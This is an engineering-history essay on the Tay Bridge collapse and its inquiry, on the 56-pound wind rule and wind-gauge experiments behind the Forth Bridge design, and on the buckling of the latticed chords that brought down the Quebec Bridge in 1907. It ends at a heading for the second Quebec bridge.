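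Because of the angle of the outer ties, a quarter of an inch of slack in one allowed about two-thirds of an inch of sideways movement. Painters working on the bridge in the summer of 1879 reported that it moved from side to side under trains, enough to spill water from a pail, and they tied down their paint pots whenever a train approached. A former provost of Dundee complained to the stationmaster about the speed of the trains and stopped taking the northbound ones.

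The official test had not detected any of this. In February 1878 Major-General Hutchinson of the Board of Trade ran six coupled 73-ton locomotives across the bridge at 40 mph. He saw only moderate deflection and no looseness in the bracing. He recommended a speed limit of 25 mph and added that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind. His test load was several times the weight of the train that fell, but it pressed downwards, and he tested the bridge in fine weather.

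Bouch argued that the wind had blown the last carriages off the rails and into the girders, and that the shock had broken the lugs. The last two vehicles were the most badly damaged, but they were also the most lightly built. His theory does not explain why towers well beyond the train also fell, and no expert except Bouch thought a collision would have been enough without the wind.

The three members of the court agreed on the main cause but signed two reports. Yolland and Barlow attributed the collapse to "the insufficiency of the cross bracing and its fastenings" in the gale. Rothery gave the better-known verdict that the bridge was "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained", and he held Bouch mainly responsible for all three faults. His colleagues thought that assigning blame was outside their task. The Spectator's *The Tay Bridge Reports*, published that July, observed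 that the members disagreed about what the court should mention but hardly about its conclusions.

Yolland and Barlow believed that the collapse began at the south end, where the train was, while Rothery thought it might have begun at the north. Yolland and Barlow also asked the Board of Trade to set rules on wind pressure, which Rothery preferred to leave to engineers. Yolland had given advice on the design he was judging. *A Conflict of Interest at the Tay Bridge Disaster Inquiry* (2022), by Robert Shiels, examines this conflict, and Martin reports that Shiels concluded it made the inquiry procedurally unsound.

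### Wind alone, or lugs already cracked

Modern engineers have reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. Martin and MacLeod built a three-dimensional computer model of one tower and applied the wind as a steady push. In their model, the windward columns begin to lift at about 53 mph, taking the two courses of stone with them, and the ties then carry more of the load. The force in the most heavily loaded tie reaches the strength of Kirkaldy's weakest assembly at 66 mph and of his average one at 68 mph. These speeds fall within force 10 on the Beaufort scale, and naval officers near the bridge estimated the wind at force 10 or 11.

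The sideways force at that point is only about 40 tons. Six equally loaded ties could resist 64, but the inner ties take more than their share, and one in the second storey fails first. The inner ties above it then fail, and the tower separates into two triangles with about a third of its former stiffness. A leeward column then breaks in compression. Photographs of the wreck do show lifted masonry on the windward side, although the falling tower could also have torn it up. *Wind Theory* presents this sequence only as a possibility.

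Lewis and Reynolds, in *Forensic engineering* (2002), worked mainly from photographs the court had ordered, which were sharp enough to enlarge about ten times. They saw lines on a broken lug from the twelfth pier and interpreted them as marks left by a crack growing in stages. They also found about six lugs with only one of their two sides broken. From this evidence and the testimony of Noble and the painters, they argued that passing trains had made the towers sway, which loosened the joints, and that fatigue cracks had then grown from the tapered holes. In their account, a local train crossed in the gale on the last evening and broke more lugs, and the heavier express that followed brought the towers down.

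Lewis and Reynolds accept that wind contributed to the collapse, but their explanation requires a much weaker wind. They rely on Baker, who inspected walls, signal boxes and the ballast on the track after the storm and concluded that the pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot. The experts at the inquiry had calculated that toppling a sound tower would take about 35 pounds per square foot.

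Part of this gap comes from different ways of converting wind speed into pressure. For winds of 59 to 68 mph, Lewis and Reynolds give 10.5 to 14 pounds, which is close to the pressure of the wind before any allowance for the shape of the structure. Martin and MacLeod give 28 pounds on the bridge at the top of force 10, which implies a shape coefficient of a little over two. Their figure is more realistic for an open girder with a train inside it. The court also judged that the buildings Baker inspected had been more sheltered than the high girders.

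A wind-only explanation has to account for the earlier gales that the bridge survived. *Fatigue Theory*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, revises the figures upwards, giving gusts of 104 mph and a pressure of 65 pounds in a force 10 storm averaging 66 mph. By the same ratio, the 68 mph gust that breaks the ties in the model would occur in a wind averaging only 43 mph, or roughly force 8. Observers near Dundee recorded force 8 or 9 in 52 of their 1,696 readings during the bridge's life. Some of those gales may have blown along the bridge, or eased while trains were crossing. But if an ordinary gale was enough, it is odd that the towers lasted until December 1879, unless they had weakened. The 2004 estimate avoids this difficulty because it requires an exceptionally strong storm, and the only reading above force 9 in those years came less than two hours after the collapse.

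The calculations against fatigue are also uncertain. In 2004 Martin and MacLeod estimated that wind had used up 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life, and that trains had made the towers swing 74,000 times. Gagg and Lewis objected in 2011 that Victorian iron may have resisted repeated loading less well than the modern iron used for comparison. Martin then recalculated with a natural frequency of 0.94 swings a second instead of 0.2. This raised the estimated damage from wind to 16 per cent, or 62 per cent if the iron could endure only a third of its breaking load, and the number of swings under trains to 370,000. He still considers fatigue secondary, but an estimate that ranges from 7 to 62 per cent cannot rule it out, especially since he and MacLeod could not calculate how hard a passing train pulled on a lug.

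The photographs are not conclusive either. A half-broken lug must have taken at least one heavy pull, but Lewis and Reynolds acknowledge that this may have happened during the collapse. Kirkaldy's five assemblies had probably been through the same traffic as the lugs that broke, and their strengths varied by only about 13 per cent from the average. Widespread cracking should have scattered the results more, though lugs with large cracks would have broken that night and never reached his laboratory.

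Fresh fracture surfaces would be the best evidence, because rust deep inside a crack would show that it had opened before the storm. But many of the cast-iron exhibits were lost in the bombing of London in 1940. A column survives in the Dundee Museum of Transport. If it came from one of the high towers and still has its lugs, engineers could examine them for cracks.

Other tests would not need old iron. The Open University suggests counting the trains from the railway's timetables and calculating the stress each put on the lugs. Engineers could then cast replica lugs with tapered holes and loose bolts, and pull them repeatedly to that stress. If the replicas survived many more pulls than the bridge's lugs had from trains, fatigue from trains would be an unlikely cause. If they cracked sooner, the towers were probably failing before the gale. A wind-tunnel model of the high girders with a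 train inside would determine the shape coefficient and show whether the wind that night was strong enough to break sound ties.

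## The Forth Bridge and the heavier margins adopted after the Tay

When the Tay Bridge fell, Bouch had already started building his suspension bridge over the Firth of Forth, near Edinburgh. Engineering's *The Forth Bridge* (1890), an account by W. Westhofen, describes his design as a steel structure with two main spans and towers 550 feet high. By the end of 1879 the builders had put up workshops, started a brickworks and built one brick pier on Inchgarvie, an island in the middle of the firth. The Tay inquiry destroyed public confidence in the design, and the four railway companies backing the bridge abandoned it.

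Bouch had allowed for the 10 pounds per square foot of wind pressure that Airy advised. Railway Wonders of the World calls this ridiculously inadequate and claims that the first heavy north-easterly gale would have brought the bridge down. That claim leaves out the factor of safety, but measurements at the site soon showed that 10 pounds was too low.

The companies asked their consulting engineers, John Fowler, Harrison, and William Barlow, to start again. Barlow had sat on the Tay inquiry. The engineers rejected a tunnel because the water was over 200 feet deep and the approaches would have been long and steep. They compared Bouch's design with three stiffer suspension bridges and a cantilever bridge that Fowler had designed with Benjamin Baker. The companies chose the cantilever, and Parliament authorised it in July 1882.

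### The rule of 56 pounds

The Board of Trade announced a committee on wind pressure in July 1880. *A Treatise on the Principles and Practice of Dock Engineering* dates the new limit to that year, which must be too early because, according to Hansard, the committee had still not reported in June 1881. The treatise also gives 40 pounds as the recognised maximum before the disaster, although the Tay court had found that the profession had no understood rule.

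Baker, in *The Forth Bridge*, a paper he read in Montreal in 1884, summarised the committee's rules:

- Engineers should provide for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot.
- They should apply it to between one and two times the area of the bridge's front face, depending on how open the lattice was.
- The ironwork should have a factor of safety of 4, and the whole bridge a factor of 2 against overturning where only its weight held it down.

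Fifty-six pounds is half a British hundredweight and one pound more than the highest pressure in Rankine's textbook, so the committee may have taken a round number near the top of the recorded range. Baker complained that the committee's recommendations "were founded on no special experiments", and the dock treatise attributes the increase to public opinion.

The wind records were doubtful. In a storm in January 1884, observers reported squalls of 150 mph. The formula then in common use, p = 0.005 × V², put the pressure of such a wind at 112 pounds per square foot. A small gauge on Inchgarvie showed 65 pounds in the same storm. Baker examined it and found that the pointer had reached the end of its travel. With Board of Trade inspectors watching, he suddenly applied a pressure of no more than 20 pounds, and the light needle overshot to 65 again.

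The modern drag coefficient for a flat plate is about 1.2, so a pressure of 56 pounds per square foot corresponds to a wind of roughly 135 mph. Fowler and Baker assumed that this wind could strike the whole bridge at once, or any part of it, from any angle. They kept the resulting stresses to a quarter of the steel's strength.

### A cantilever more than ten times longer

The bridge has three steel towers, each with a 680-foot arm on either side. Girders 350 feet long join the arms over the two channels, making each main span 1,710 feet. The journal Engineering identified only one earlier railway bridge of this type, with a span of 148 feet. By span alone, the Forth Bridge was a much larger extrapolation than the Dee or Tay bridges.

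Fowler and Baker calculated the stresses for their own design rather than simply enlarging the earlier bridge. Much of the load was the weight of the steel, which they could not know until they had chosen the size of every part. They therefore drew the parts in detail, measured their weight from the drawings and recalculated the stresses, repeating the process several times. They also specified steel that met standards already proved in shipbuilding. Parliament required Board of Trade inspectors to report on the work four times a year, according to the Open University's *Forth Bridge*.

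The towers are 120 feet wide at the base and 33 feet at the top. A sideways force F at height h adds a load of

F × h / b

to the leeward legs and takes the same amount off the windward ones, where b is the width of the base. A force of 1,000 tons at a height of 200 feet therefore adds about 1,670 tons on a 120-foot base. On a base only 33 feet wide it would add about 6,060. Each tower stands on four masonry piers, and 48 steel bolts, each 24 feet long, run down into every pier. The designers expected the weight of the bridge to hold it in place without them in all but the most improbable hurricane.

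The main compression members are steel tubes up to 12 feet in diameter, while the tension members are open lattice girders. Baker based his formulas for buckling on his own tests of columns. The stress at which a column first bends is

f = (0.44 − 0.002 × r) × (t + 18) for a tube,

f = (0.40 − 0.004 × r) × (t + 18) for a lattice column,

where r is the length divided by the diameter and t is the strength of the steel, both stresses being in tons per square inch. For 34-ton steel under a steady load and a column 30 diameters long, the tube bends at 19.8 tons and the lattice at 14.6. The tube therefore carries about a third more on the same amount of metal.

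The Board of Trade's limit of a quarter of the breaking strength was the same for steady and changing loads. Baker checked his sizes against a second set of rules that reflected experiments on fatigue. He took the strength of the tension steel as 30 tons under a steady load, 20 under one that frequently came and went, and 10 under one that frequently reversed between tension and compression. He then divided each figure by three. For columns he allowed 40 per cent of the stress at which they began to bend.

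His table of the greatest forces, in tons, shows where the wind mattered:

| Member | Dead load | Trains | Wind | Total | Stress (tons/sq in) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tube of arm | 2,282 | 1,022 | 2,920 | 6,224 | 7.5 |
| Top member of arm | 2,253 | 997 | 544 | 3,794 | 7.5 |
| Tower column | 1,550 | 705 | 1,024 | 3,279 | 7.0 |
| Diagonal strut | 802 | 167 | 414 | 1,383 | 7.0 |
| Diagonal tie | 754 | 186 | 194 | 1,134 | 7.0 |

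The assumed wind causes nearly half the force in the bottom tube, almost three times as much as the trains do. The steel has a strength of at least 34 tons, which gives the tube a safety factor of 4.5 against crushing. The factor against buckling is only 2.9, because by Baker's formula a tube ten diameters long would start to bend at about 22 tons under a steady load.

The first estimate was 42,000 tons of steel. Later alterations and thicker sections required about 16,000 more, an increase of 38 per cent. The Open University gives the resulting 58,000 tons as the weight of the bridge, but some of that steel became scrap or went into temporary works. The tenders ranged from £1,487,000 to £2,301,760, and the builders exceeded the contract price and the time allowed.

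### Small gauges and large ones

In the summer of 1882 Fowler and Baker set up three wind gauges on the old castle on Inchgarvie. The largest was a board of 300 square feet, 20 feet long and 15 feet high. The other two were plates of 1½ square feet, one facing the same way as the board and the other turning with the wind. Baker had predicted, against the opinion of many engineers, that the board would show a lower pressure per square foot than the small plates.

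After two years he grouped the readings by the strength of the wind on the revolving plate. These are his averages for westerly winds, in pounds per square foot:

| Small revolving plate | Small fixed plate | Large board | Board as share of fixed plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 7.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 62% |
| 12.4 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 63% |
| 17.1 | 17.9 | 12.7 | 71% |
| 21.0 | 22.8 | 19.0 | 84% |
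| 27.0 | 28.6 | 18.3 | 64% |
| 32.5 | 38.6 | 21.5 | 56% |

Baker concluded that the wind pressure on a large, heavy board was about two-thirds of what an ordinary light gauge indicated. He did not fully trust any of the instruments, and the bottom rows rest on few readings because strong gales were rare. The dock treatise cites a similar comparison by the engineer John Wolfe Barry, who found that the large gauge at the Forth read 38.7 per cent lower than the small one. At Tower Bridge in London, where the two gauges differed more in size, the gap was over 70 per cent.

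Baker's main explanation was that wind near the ground is never uniform, so its fastest streams strike different parts of a large surface at different moments. If a gust presses on a fifth of the board at 40 pounds per square foot while the pressure on the rest is 15, the average over the whole board is 20. A small plate in the gust's path will record 40. Heavy objects also respond too slowly to register a very short gust in full.

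A simple model shows how far this averaging can go. If a surface consists of n patches whose gusts are independent, the highest average pressure on it is roughly

m + k × s / √n,

where m is the mean pressure, s the typical size of the fluctuations and k a number that depends on how rare a peak the engineer wants to cover. With m = 15, s = 10 and k = 2.5, a single patch peaks at 40 pounds, 16 patches together at about 21, and 400 at about 16. In real wind, neighbouring patches share gusts, so the fall is slower. The pressure never drops below m, however large the surface.

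This supports the principle behind Airy's advice to Bouch, but not Airy's figure. Baker measured how far the wind made his ship lean as it entered Dublin harbour in a heavy gale, and calculated an average pressure of 12 pounds per square foot over about 6,000 square feet of its side. That was more than the maximum Bouch had allowed for, and Baker estimated that a small gauge would have shown at least twice as much.

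During a gale in March 1886, two round plates set into the large board, each about 18 inches across, recorded 28½ pounds at the centre and 22 in an upper corner, while the whole board recorded 19. Some of this difference would occur even in a steady wind, because air escapes round the edges of a board and presses hardest near the middle.

A gust on one arm of a tower twists the bridge, so uneven wind can be worse than uniform wind in this respect. Baker calculated the effect of a hurricane on one arm while the air around the opposite arm was calm.

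He also needed to know how much of the bridge the wind would push on, since front members partly shelter those behind. Real wind was too irregular for testing models, so he hung a light rod from a string tied at its middle, with a model on one end and a flat card on the other, and let it swing through still air. If the model met more resistance than the card, it lagged and twisted the string. He changed the size of the card until the rod swung without twisting. The card's area was then the flat area that met the same resistance as the model.

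The committee assumed that a solid front girder completely sheltered the one behind it. Baker found that two discs four diameters apart met 1.8 times the resistance of one, so the assumption could be unsafe, although a solid floor between the girders greatly reduced the effect. For the Forth, he and Fowler had counted twice the front area for lattice and half that for tubes. Engineering reports that the calculated stresses were therefore too high in every case, but when Baker tested a metal model of two pairs of arms, it met 9 per cent more resistance than calculated. He considered this close enough because the excess was in the low tubes, where wind has less leverage.

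### Whether the bridge was too strong

Many contemporaries disliked the bridge's appearance. The designer and writer William Morris called it "the supremist specimen of ugliness" (quoted in History Today's *Forth Railway Bridge, 1888*). Baker answered such critics with Francis Bacon's remark that "Houses are built to live in, and not to look on". Jack's *The Full Picture* describes how taste later turned in the bridge's favour, and UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015.

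The charge of waste is more serious. The dock treatise calls 56 pounds "undoubtedly excessive", and Baker himself thought it considerably more than the bridge would ever meet. He had told the Tay inquiry that he would use 28. Halving the wind load in his table would cut the force in the bottom tube by 23 per cent, in the tower column by 16 and in the top member by 7. Lighter members would also have less of their own weight to support, so the designers could have thinned them further. If all the dead load fell in proportion, the savings would reach about 37, 30 and 18 per cent. The true figures would be lower, because the track and floor would weigh the same. The extra wind allowance may therefore account for something like a quarter of the steel.

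The Open University judges the bridge at least twice as secure as it needed to be, but offers no calculation. Baker's figures support this for wind, the one load that nobody could calculate. The wind allowance was twice what he preferred, and most of the additional steel went to resist it. His figures do not support the claim for the weight of the bridge and its trains, which cause more than half the force in every member in the table. Engineers understood those loads well, and Fowler and Baker used the customary safety factor of four for them.

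The Forth engineers' figure of 56 pounds may not have been far too high. According to Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, modern British codes would require more than 50 for the Tay Bridge. The comparison is loose, because the modern figure probably allows for the shape of the structure, whereas the Forth engineers applied theirs to as much as twice the front area. Modern designers also use a much smaller factor of safety with their figure. Even so, the gap between the two standards is narrower than the critics implied, and nobody in the 1880s could have shown how much steel was safe to leave out. Stanton records in *Experiments on Wind-Pressure* that wind on structures was the first subject proposed for the engineering department of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He began that work in 1902, twelve years after the Forth Bridge opened.

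The steel also had a commercial purpose, because the railway companies needed passengers to cross a long, exposed bridge on the railway that had lost a train in the Tay. The brief called for a structure free enough from vibration to win public confidence. Economy came last in Engineering's list of aims, after stiffness, safety during construction and proven materials. The Herald nevertheless reports that the companies chose the design because it was the cheapest, at an estimated cost of just over £1.5 million. Both accounts can be true if it was the cheapest design that met the other conditions.

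Engineers in other countries soon copied the Forth Bridge's cantilever design. According to *American Scientist*, many of them came to prefer it for carrying heavy trains over wide rivers and gorges. The Board of Trade's limits on wind and stress applied only to British railways, so engineers elsewhere could use the design without following them. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure* notes that bridge designers gradually reduced their margins over the following decades. By the early twentieth century, a company was building a cantilever near Quebec with a main span 90 feet longer than the Forth's.

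## The Quebec Bridge, 1907: buckling of large built-up columns

The cantilever bridge was to carry two railway tracks, two tramlines and two roadways over the St Lawrence, a few miles upstream of Quebec. The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania designed and built the steelwork under its designing engineer, Peter Szlapka. Theodore Cooper, a prominent bridge engineer in New York, checked the plans for the owner, the Quebec Bridge Company. Late in the afternoon of 29 August 1907, the southern half, which reached well out over the river, fell in about 15 seconds.

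The *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), by a Canadian Royal Commission of three engineers, concluded that two lower chords, A9-L and A9-R, had given way. The lower chords were the large compression members along the bottom of the bridge. These two were on opposite sides of the bridge, just landward of the main pier.

### Four ribs and a lattice

Leonhard Euler, an eighteenth-century Swiss mathematician, worked out the load at which a straight, slender column with freely turning ends will buckle:

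P = π² × E × I / L².

E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length of the column, and I measures how far the cross-section spreads from the line about which it bends. For a flat plate, I is the width times the cube of the thickness, divided by 12, so a thin plate bends very easily across its thickness.

Chord A9-L was 57 feet long and had 781 square inches of steel in four upright ribs, set side by side with gaps between them. Each rib was roughly 54 inches deep and 3.6 inches thick, which makes I about 210 in⁴. With E at 29 million pounds per square inch, a single rib standing alone would buckle under about 128,000 pounds. By Szlapka's calculation, each rib was carrying about 3.5 million pounds on the day of the collapse, about 27 times as much.

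If the same four ribs were spread evenly across five and a half feet and joined so rigidly that they could bend only as one piece, the buckling load would be some 500 times higher. The steel would yield long before the chord reached that load, so buckling would no longer limit its strength. Nearly all of the chord's resistance to buckling therefore depended on the connections between the ribs.

Light diagonal bars, riveted across the top and bottom edges of the ribs, did that job. Engineers call this a lattice. When you bend a pack of cards, the cards slide over one another and the pack offers little resistance, but if you glue them together it becomes stiff. The lattice is the glue. In a perfectly straight chord with the load exactly along its centre it has nothing to do. As soon as the chord bows, the load runs at a slight angle to the steel, and part of it pushes across the chord:

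V = P × slope.

The lattice must carry this sideways force V, called shear. A solid wall, like those of the Forth Bridge's tubes, deforms very little under it. Lattice bars stretch and their rivets slip, which lets the chord bow further and increases the shear again. A latticed column therefore buckles at a lower load than a solid one with the same area and width, and if the lattice breaks, each rib has to resist buckling separately.

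The Phoenix company gave A9-L about the same latticing as A1-L, a chord at the far end of the anchor arm with the same outside dimensions but only 301 square inches of steel. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) compares the Quebec chord with those of other large cantilever bridges. For its size, the Quebec chord had less lattice, fewer rivets and less sideways stiffness than any of the earlier chords. The Blackwell's Island Bridge in New York, which other engineers were designing at the same time, was much closer to the Quebec proportions in many details.

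### What engineers knew about large columns

American engineers had used latticed columns successfully for about 25 years, sizing the lattice by rules of thumb. The Royal Commission attributed this success to low stresses. Designers had seldom loaded the steel much above half its elastic limit, the stress beyond which it does not spring back fully, so weak latticing had rarely mattered. The Quebec specification's clauses on latticing came from small-bridge practice, and the bridge's designers complied with them all.

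Engineers had tested some full-sized columns, and the commissioners collected the American results. The usual formula for column strength did not fit the tests of larger columns very well, and none of the columns tested came near the size of the Quebec chords. At 32,000 pounds per square inch, breaking chord A9-L would have taken a load of 25 million pounds. The testing machine at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts had a capacity of about 800,000 pounds, enough at that stress to break a column with a cross-section of 25 square inches. The steel mills' routine tests used samples with a cross-section of about half a square inch, and the commissioners knew of no experiment that related the strength of such samples to that of wide plates riveted together into a rib.

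The designers could have tested a scale model instead of using a machine thirty times larger. By Euler's formula, the stress at which a column buckles depends only on its material's stiffness and its proportions, so an accurate scale model should buckle at the same stress as the original. A model one-third the length has one-ninth of the cross-section, so it needs one-ninth of the force. Rivets and thin plates cannot be scaled down perfectly, but even a rough model would have tested the lattice. On this point, the commissioners mainly criticized the designers for having a testing machine and not using it to check their theories.

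### A longer span and higher stresses

The Phoenix company's first plans, of 1897, had a main span of 1,600 feet. In May 1900 Cooper recommended 1,800. The longer span would put the piers closer to the shore, where builders could finish them at least a year sooner and with less danger from ice. The shorter schedule would also help the company raise money. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* mentions speculation that Cooper wanted to beat the Forth Bridge's record, which any span over 1,710 feet would have done, but the documented practical reasons are enough to explain his recommendation.

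Cooper estimated that the extra cost would be only $200,000 if he could change the specification. He changed it in 1903, after a proposed government guarantee of the company's bonds had revived the project. He increased the train loads, reduced the wind loads and raised the permitted stresses. The new limits for the chords were about 21,000 pounds per square inch under ordinary loads, and 24,000 under an extreme combination of wind and much heavier trains. The Royal Commission believed that no bridge had been designed for such high working stresses before.

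In a very long span, most of the steel supports the bridge's own weight, so designing for a lower stress makes the bridge heavier, and the added weight requires still more steel. The commissioners accepted this argument for high stresses, but other designers had dealt with the problem by using stronger metal. The Forth engineers used a steel about 25 per cent stronger for their compression members, and the Blackwell's Island engineers used a nickel alloy for some of their tension members. Cooper had sat on a committee that reported favourably on nickel steel in 1903, yet he preferred to load ordinary steel as heavily as he thought safe.

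The margin was thinner than he supposed. These are the stresses that matter for the lower chords, as the commissioners gave or estimated them:

| Stress in the lower chords | Pounds per square inch |
|---|---|
| Half the breaking stress, the most the commissioners would allow | 16,000 |
| Szlapka's figure for A9-L on 29 August 1907 | 18,000 |
| Cooper's limit under ordinary loads | 21,000 |
| Cooper's limit under extreme loads | 24,000 |
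| Possible elastic limit of the riveted plates | 27,000 |
| Elastic limit that Cooper apparently assumed | 32,000 |
| Highest breaking stress that a designer could safely expect | 32,000 |

Under extreme loads the factor of safety would have been 32,000 divided by 24,000, or 1.33. That is lower than UNC Charlotte's figure for the Dee girders, and it assumes that the lattice would hold and that the designers had calculated the loads correctly.

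Robert Douglas, the government's bridge engineer, objected to the stresses in July 1903. His chief sided with Cooper, and Douglas had no further say. When the government then proposed to hire an engineer to check the drawings, Cooper replied that this would make him a subordinate, "which I cannot accept", and the proposal lapsed.

### Eleven million pounds of missing weight

Szlapka defended the high stresses by pointing out that most of the load would be dead load. A designer can calculate the weight of steel much more exactly than the effect of trains or wind, so this is a fair argument, but only if somebody does the calculation.

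Fowler and Baker had repeated the calculation several times for the Forth Bridge as their drawings developed. The Quebec specification required the assumed weight to be no less than the actual weight. In April 1904 Szlapka told the Quebec Bridge Company's chief engineer, Edward Hoare, that the bridge would weigh about 62,720,000 pounds. The weight calculated from the finished drawings was 73,312,504 pounds, 17 per cent more, and the steel delivered weighed 1 per cent more than that.

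The source of the low figure is less clear. STRUCTURE magazine's *The Quebec Bridge Part 1* says that Szlapka kept the estimate he had made for a 1,600-foot span, and Engineers Ireland gives the same account. The Royal Commission's figures do not fully fit this account. The company's 1899 tender for the shorter span put the steel at 22,968 gross tons, or about 51 million pounds, so by 1904 Szlapka had already added more than a fifth. He may have worked from a later estimate for 1,600 feet. The commissioners considered some error in the first guess unavoidable and mainly blamed the failure to repeat the calculation.

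By early 1905 the drawings of the anchor arm were complete enough for its weight to be calculated to within 1 or 2 per cent. Erection of the main steelwork had not begun, and the workshop had fabricated only a small part of the steel. No one added up the weights. The drawing office was under pressure to keep the workshop supplied with drawings, and Szlapka trusted his figures. Cooper had asked him whether they were sound and had accepted his assurance that they were.

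Cooper learned of the error from an inspector's report in February 1906. By then the workshop had finished the anchor arm, and six of its ten panels were standing. He estimated that the stresses would rise by 7 to 10 per cent and let the work continue. He later recalled telling Szlapka that "we would have to submit to it", according to STRUCTURE magazine.

His estimate was reasonable. The Royal Commission estimated that dead load caused roughly two-thirds of the stress in the main members, so 18 per cent more weight, spread evenly, would raise the total stress by about 12 per cent. The commissioners put the actual rise at nearly 10 per cent. But Cooper had already used up most of the safety margin when he set the allowable stresses, and the rest was too small to cover the increase. The commissioners judged that the weight error alone would have required condemning the finished bridge, even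 if the chords had been sound.

### August 1907

The builders worked outwards from the south shore, and every piece they added over the water increased the compression in the lower chords near the main pier. By the end of 1906 the cantilever arm was almost complete. In July 1907 they started on the suspended span, which hung from the arm's tip.

The joints between chords needed care at this stage because the chord ends, which the workshop had planed to butt together, would meet squarely only when the finished bridge had settled into its final shape. Until then, bolted plates held the ends in line and they touched along one edge, so the load did not run down the middle of the chords. Inspectors had already noticed wavy ribs and mismatched ends. In June, Norman McLure, a young engineer who inspected the erection for Cooper, reported four mismatched joints. Cooper told him the problem was not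 serious.

On 6 August McLure reported bent ribs at a joint in the cantilever arm, and the engineers spent three weeks arguing by letter about the cause. John Deans, chief engineer of the Phoenix company, said the ribs had been bent in the workshop. McLure was fairly sure they were straight when installed and had bent under load. Cooper rejected every explanation he was sent and proposed that a swinging beam had struck the chord, but McLure found no mark of a blow. In these letters, no one raised the possibility that the chords were too weak.

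Cooper was in his sixties and in poor health. According to ENR, he never visited the site after work on the superstructure began. Hoare was on hand, but he had never worked on a bridge longer than about 300 feet, according to UNC Charlotte.

On the morning of 27 August an inspector named Kinloch saw that A9-L had bent sharply. One of its ribs, which McLure had measured at ¾ inch out of line little more than a week earlier, was now out by 2¼ inches. Kinloch and Benjamin Yenser, the foreman in charge of erection, were alarmed, but Arthur Birks, the Phoenix company's engineer on the site, maintained that the bend was old. He knew how carefully his superiors had worked, and he could calculate that the chord was still carrying much less than its intended load.

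He also had a possible cause for the bend, because A9-L had fallen in the storage yard in 1905 and needed repairs. But the fall would have bent the chord at right angles to the bend they were now measuring, and the man who had looked after it in the yard insisted it was straight when it left. The engineers could have settled the argument by measuring the chord again the next day, but no one did.

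Yenser announced that he would stop work, but changed his mind overnight and moved the erection crane forward. Hoare agreed, and wrote to Cooper that stopping would hurt morale and might lose them the workforce for the season, while moving the crane added only about 50 pounds per square inch to the stress in the chord. His figure was correct, but it was less than 0.3 per cent of the stress already there, which also shows how near the limit the chord was.

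McLure took the measurements to New York by train, since the men were already uneasy and the engineers did not want to discuss the matter by telegraph or telephone. The messages of 29 August went as follows:

- McLure met Cooper in New York soon after 11 in the morning. He told Cooper, wrongly, that erection had stopped.
- At 12.16 Cooper telegraphed the Phoenix company's office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He thought this would bring quicker action than a message to Quebec.
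- The telegram arrived at 1.15. Deans read it at about 3 and arranged to meet McLure, but sent no order to the site.
- McLure had promised to wire Cooper's decision to Kinloch, and did not do so.
- Towards evening McLure, Deans and Szlapka agreed to wait until morning for a further letter from Birks. The bridge fell at almost that minute.

Legion Magazine adds that Cooper expected Phoenixville to pass the warning on. A timely order could have saved the men, though probably not the bridge. The Royal Commission found that nothing anyone did after 27 August would have prevented the collapse. The commissioners thought the bridge might have stood for some days without further load.

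Szlapka made a calculation that day that, read properly, explains the collapse. He took the average bend in A9-L as 1½ inches and the total load as 14 million pounds. A bend of 1½ inches at the middle of a 57-foot chord gives a slope of about 1 in 228, and dividing 14 million pounds by 228 gives a shear of roughly 61,600 pounds. Four lattice bars at about 45 degrees shared this shear, so each carried 21,600 pounds. That load stressed the rivets at the ends of the bars to 18,000 pounds per square inch, the highest stress the specification allowed for them under any load.

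Tests by a railway engineers' association in 1904 had shown that riveted joints start to slip between 12,000 and 15,000 pounds. Szlapka had also treated the bent chord as two straight pieces meeting at an angle. If it curved smoothly, the slope at its ends would be 1.5 times as large, and the rivet stress would be about 28,000 pounds. So the rivets were almost certainly slipping. Each slip let the chord bow further and increased the load on the lattice, which would explain why the bend tripled in little more than a week. Deans and Szlapka saw these figures and decided that work could continue.

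Kinloch, who knew the structure better than most, thought A9-L slowly gave way and shifted its load across the bridge to A9-R, which burst. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006) gives the same order of failure.

### The findings

The commissioners attributed the collapse to errors of judgment by Szlapka, who designed the chords, and Cooper, who approved them. They found no negligence, lack of ordinary professional knowledge or wish to economise, and concluded that the problem, one of the hardest of the day, had been beyond the two men's ability. The steel was good, and the workmanship was sound apart from small errors in the ribs and joints that had probably contributed to the collapse.

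The commissioners and the Phoenix company both ran tests after the collapse, including some on model columns. The commissioners concluded that the lattice had left the chords dangerously weak for the loads they had to carry. Struts between the ribs, which Cooper had suggested for the bent joint, might have stopped the bowing, but other parts of the ribs would soon have buckled and the rivets sheared. The commissioners also said, though most later accounts omit it, that they had no evidence the chords would have failed under working loads if the load had run exactly along their centres. The loosely bolted joints had pushed the load off centre, so the weak lattice was not the only cause of the failure.

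The royal commission concluded that engineers did not yet know enough about steel columns to design a bridge of this size economically. They could build a safe one, but only with much more metal than they would need if they knew more.

C. C. Schneider, a consulting engineer whose review of the design the government printed with the Royal Commission's report, disagreed. He held that a designer could calculate the forces in a lattice accurately enough to make it as strong as the ribs. Szlapka's calculation partly supports this view, since it needed no new theory. But its result depends entirely on the bend that the designer assumes. With a bend of half an inch, the same calculation gives a stress of only 6,000 pounds per square inch on the rivets, and the lattice looks ample. Nobody knew before the bridge went up how crooked such a large chord would be, which is the kind of thing engineers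 learn from tests. Still, an engineer who accepted either opinion would have used a much heavier lattice.

Schneider also concluded that the bridge would have been unsafe even if its designers had followed Cooper's specification exactly, because the permitted stresses were too high for the lower chords and for the posts over the piers. As built, the lower chords of the two main arms needed at least 50 per cent more steel. He advised the government to scrap the design and keep only the span length and, with changes, the piers.

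### The second bridge and the accident of 1916

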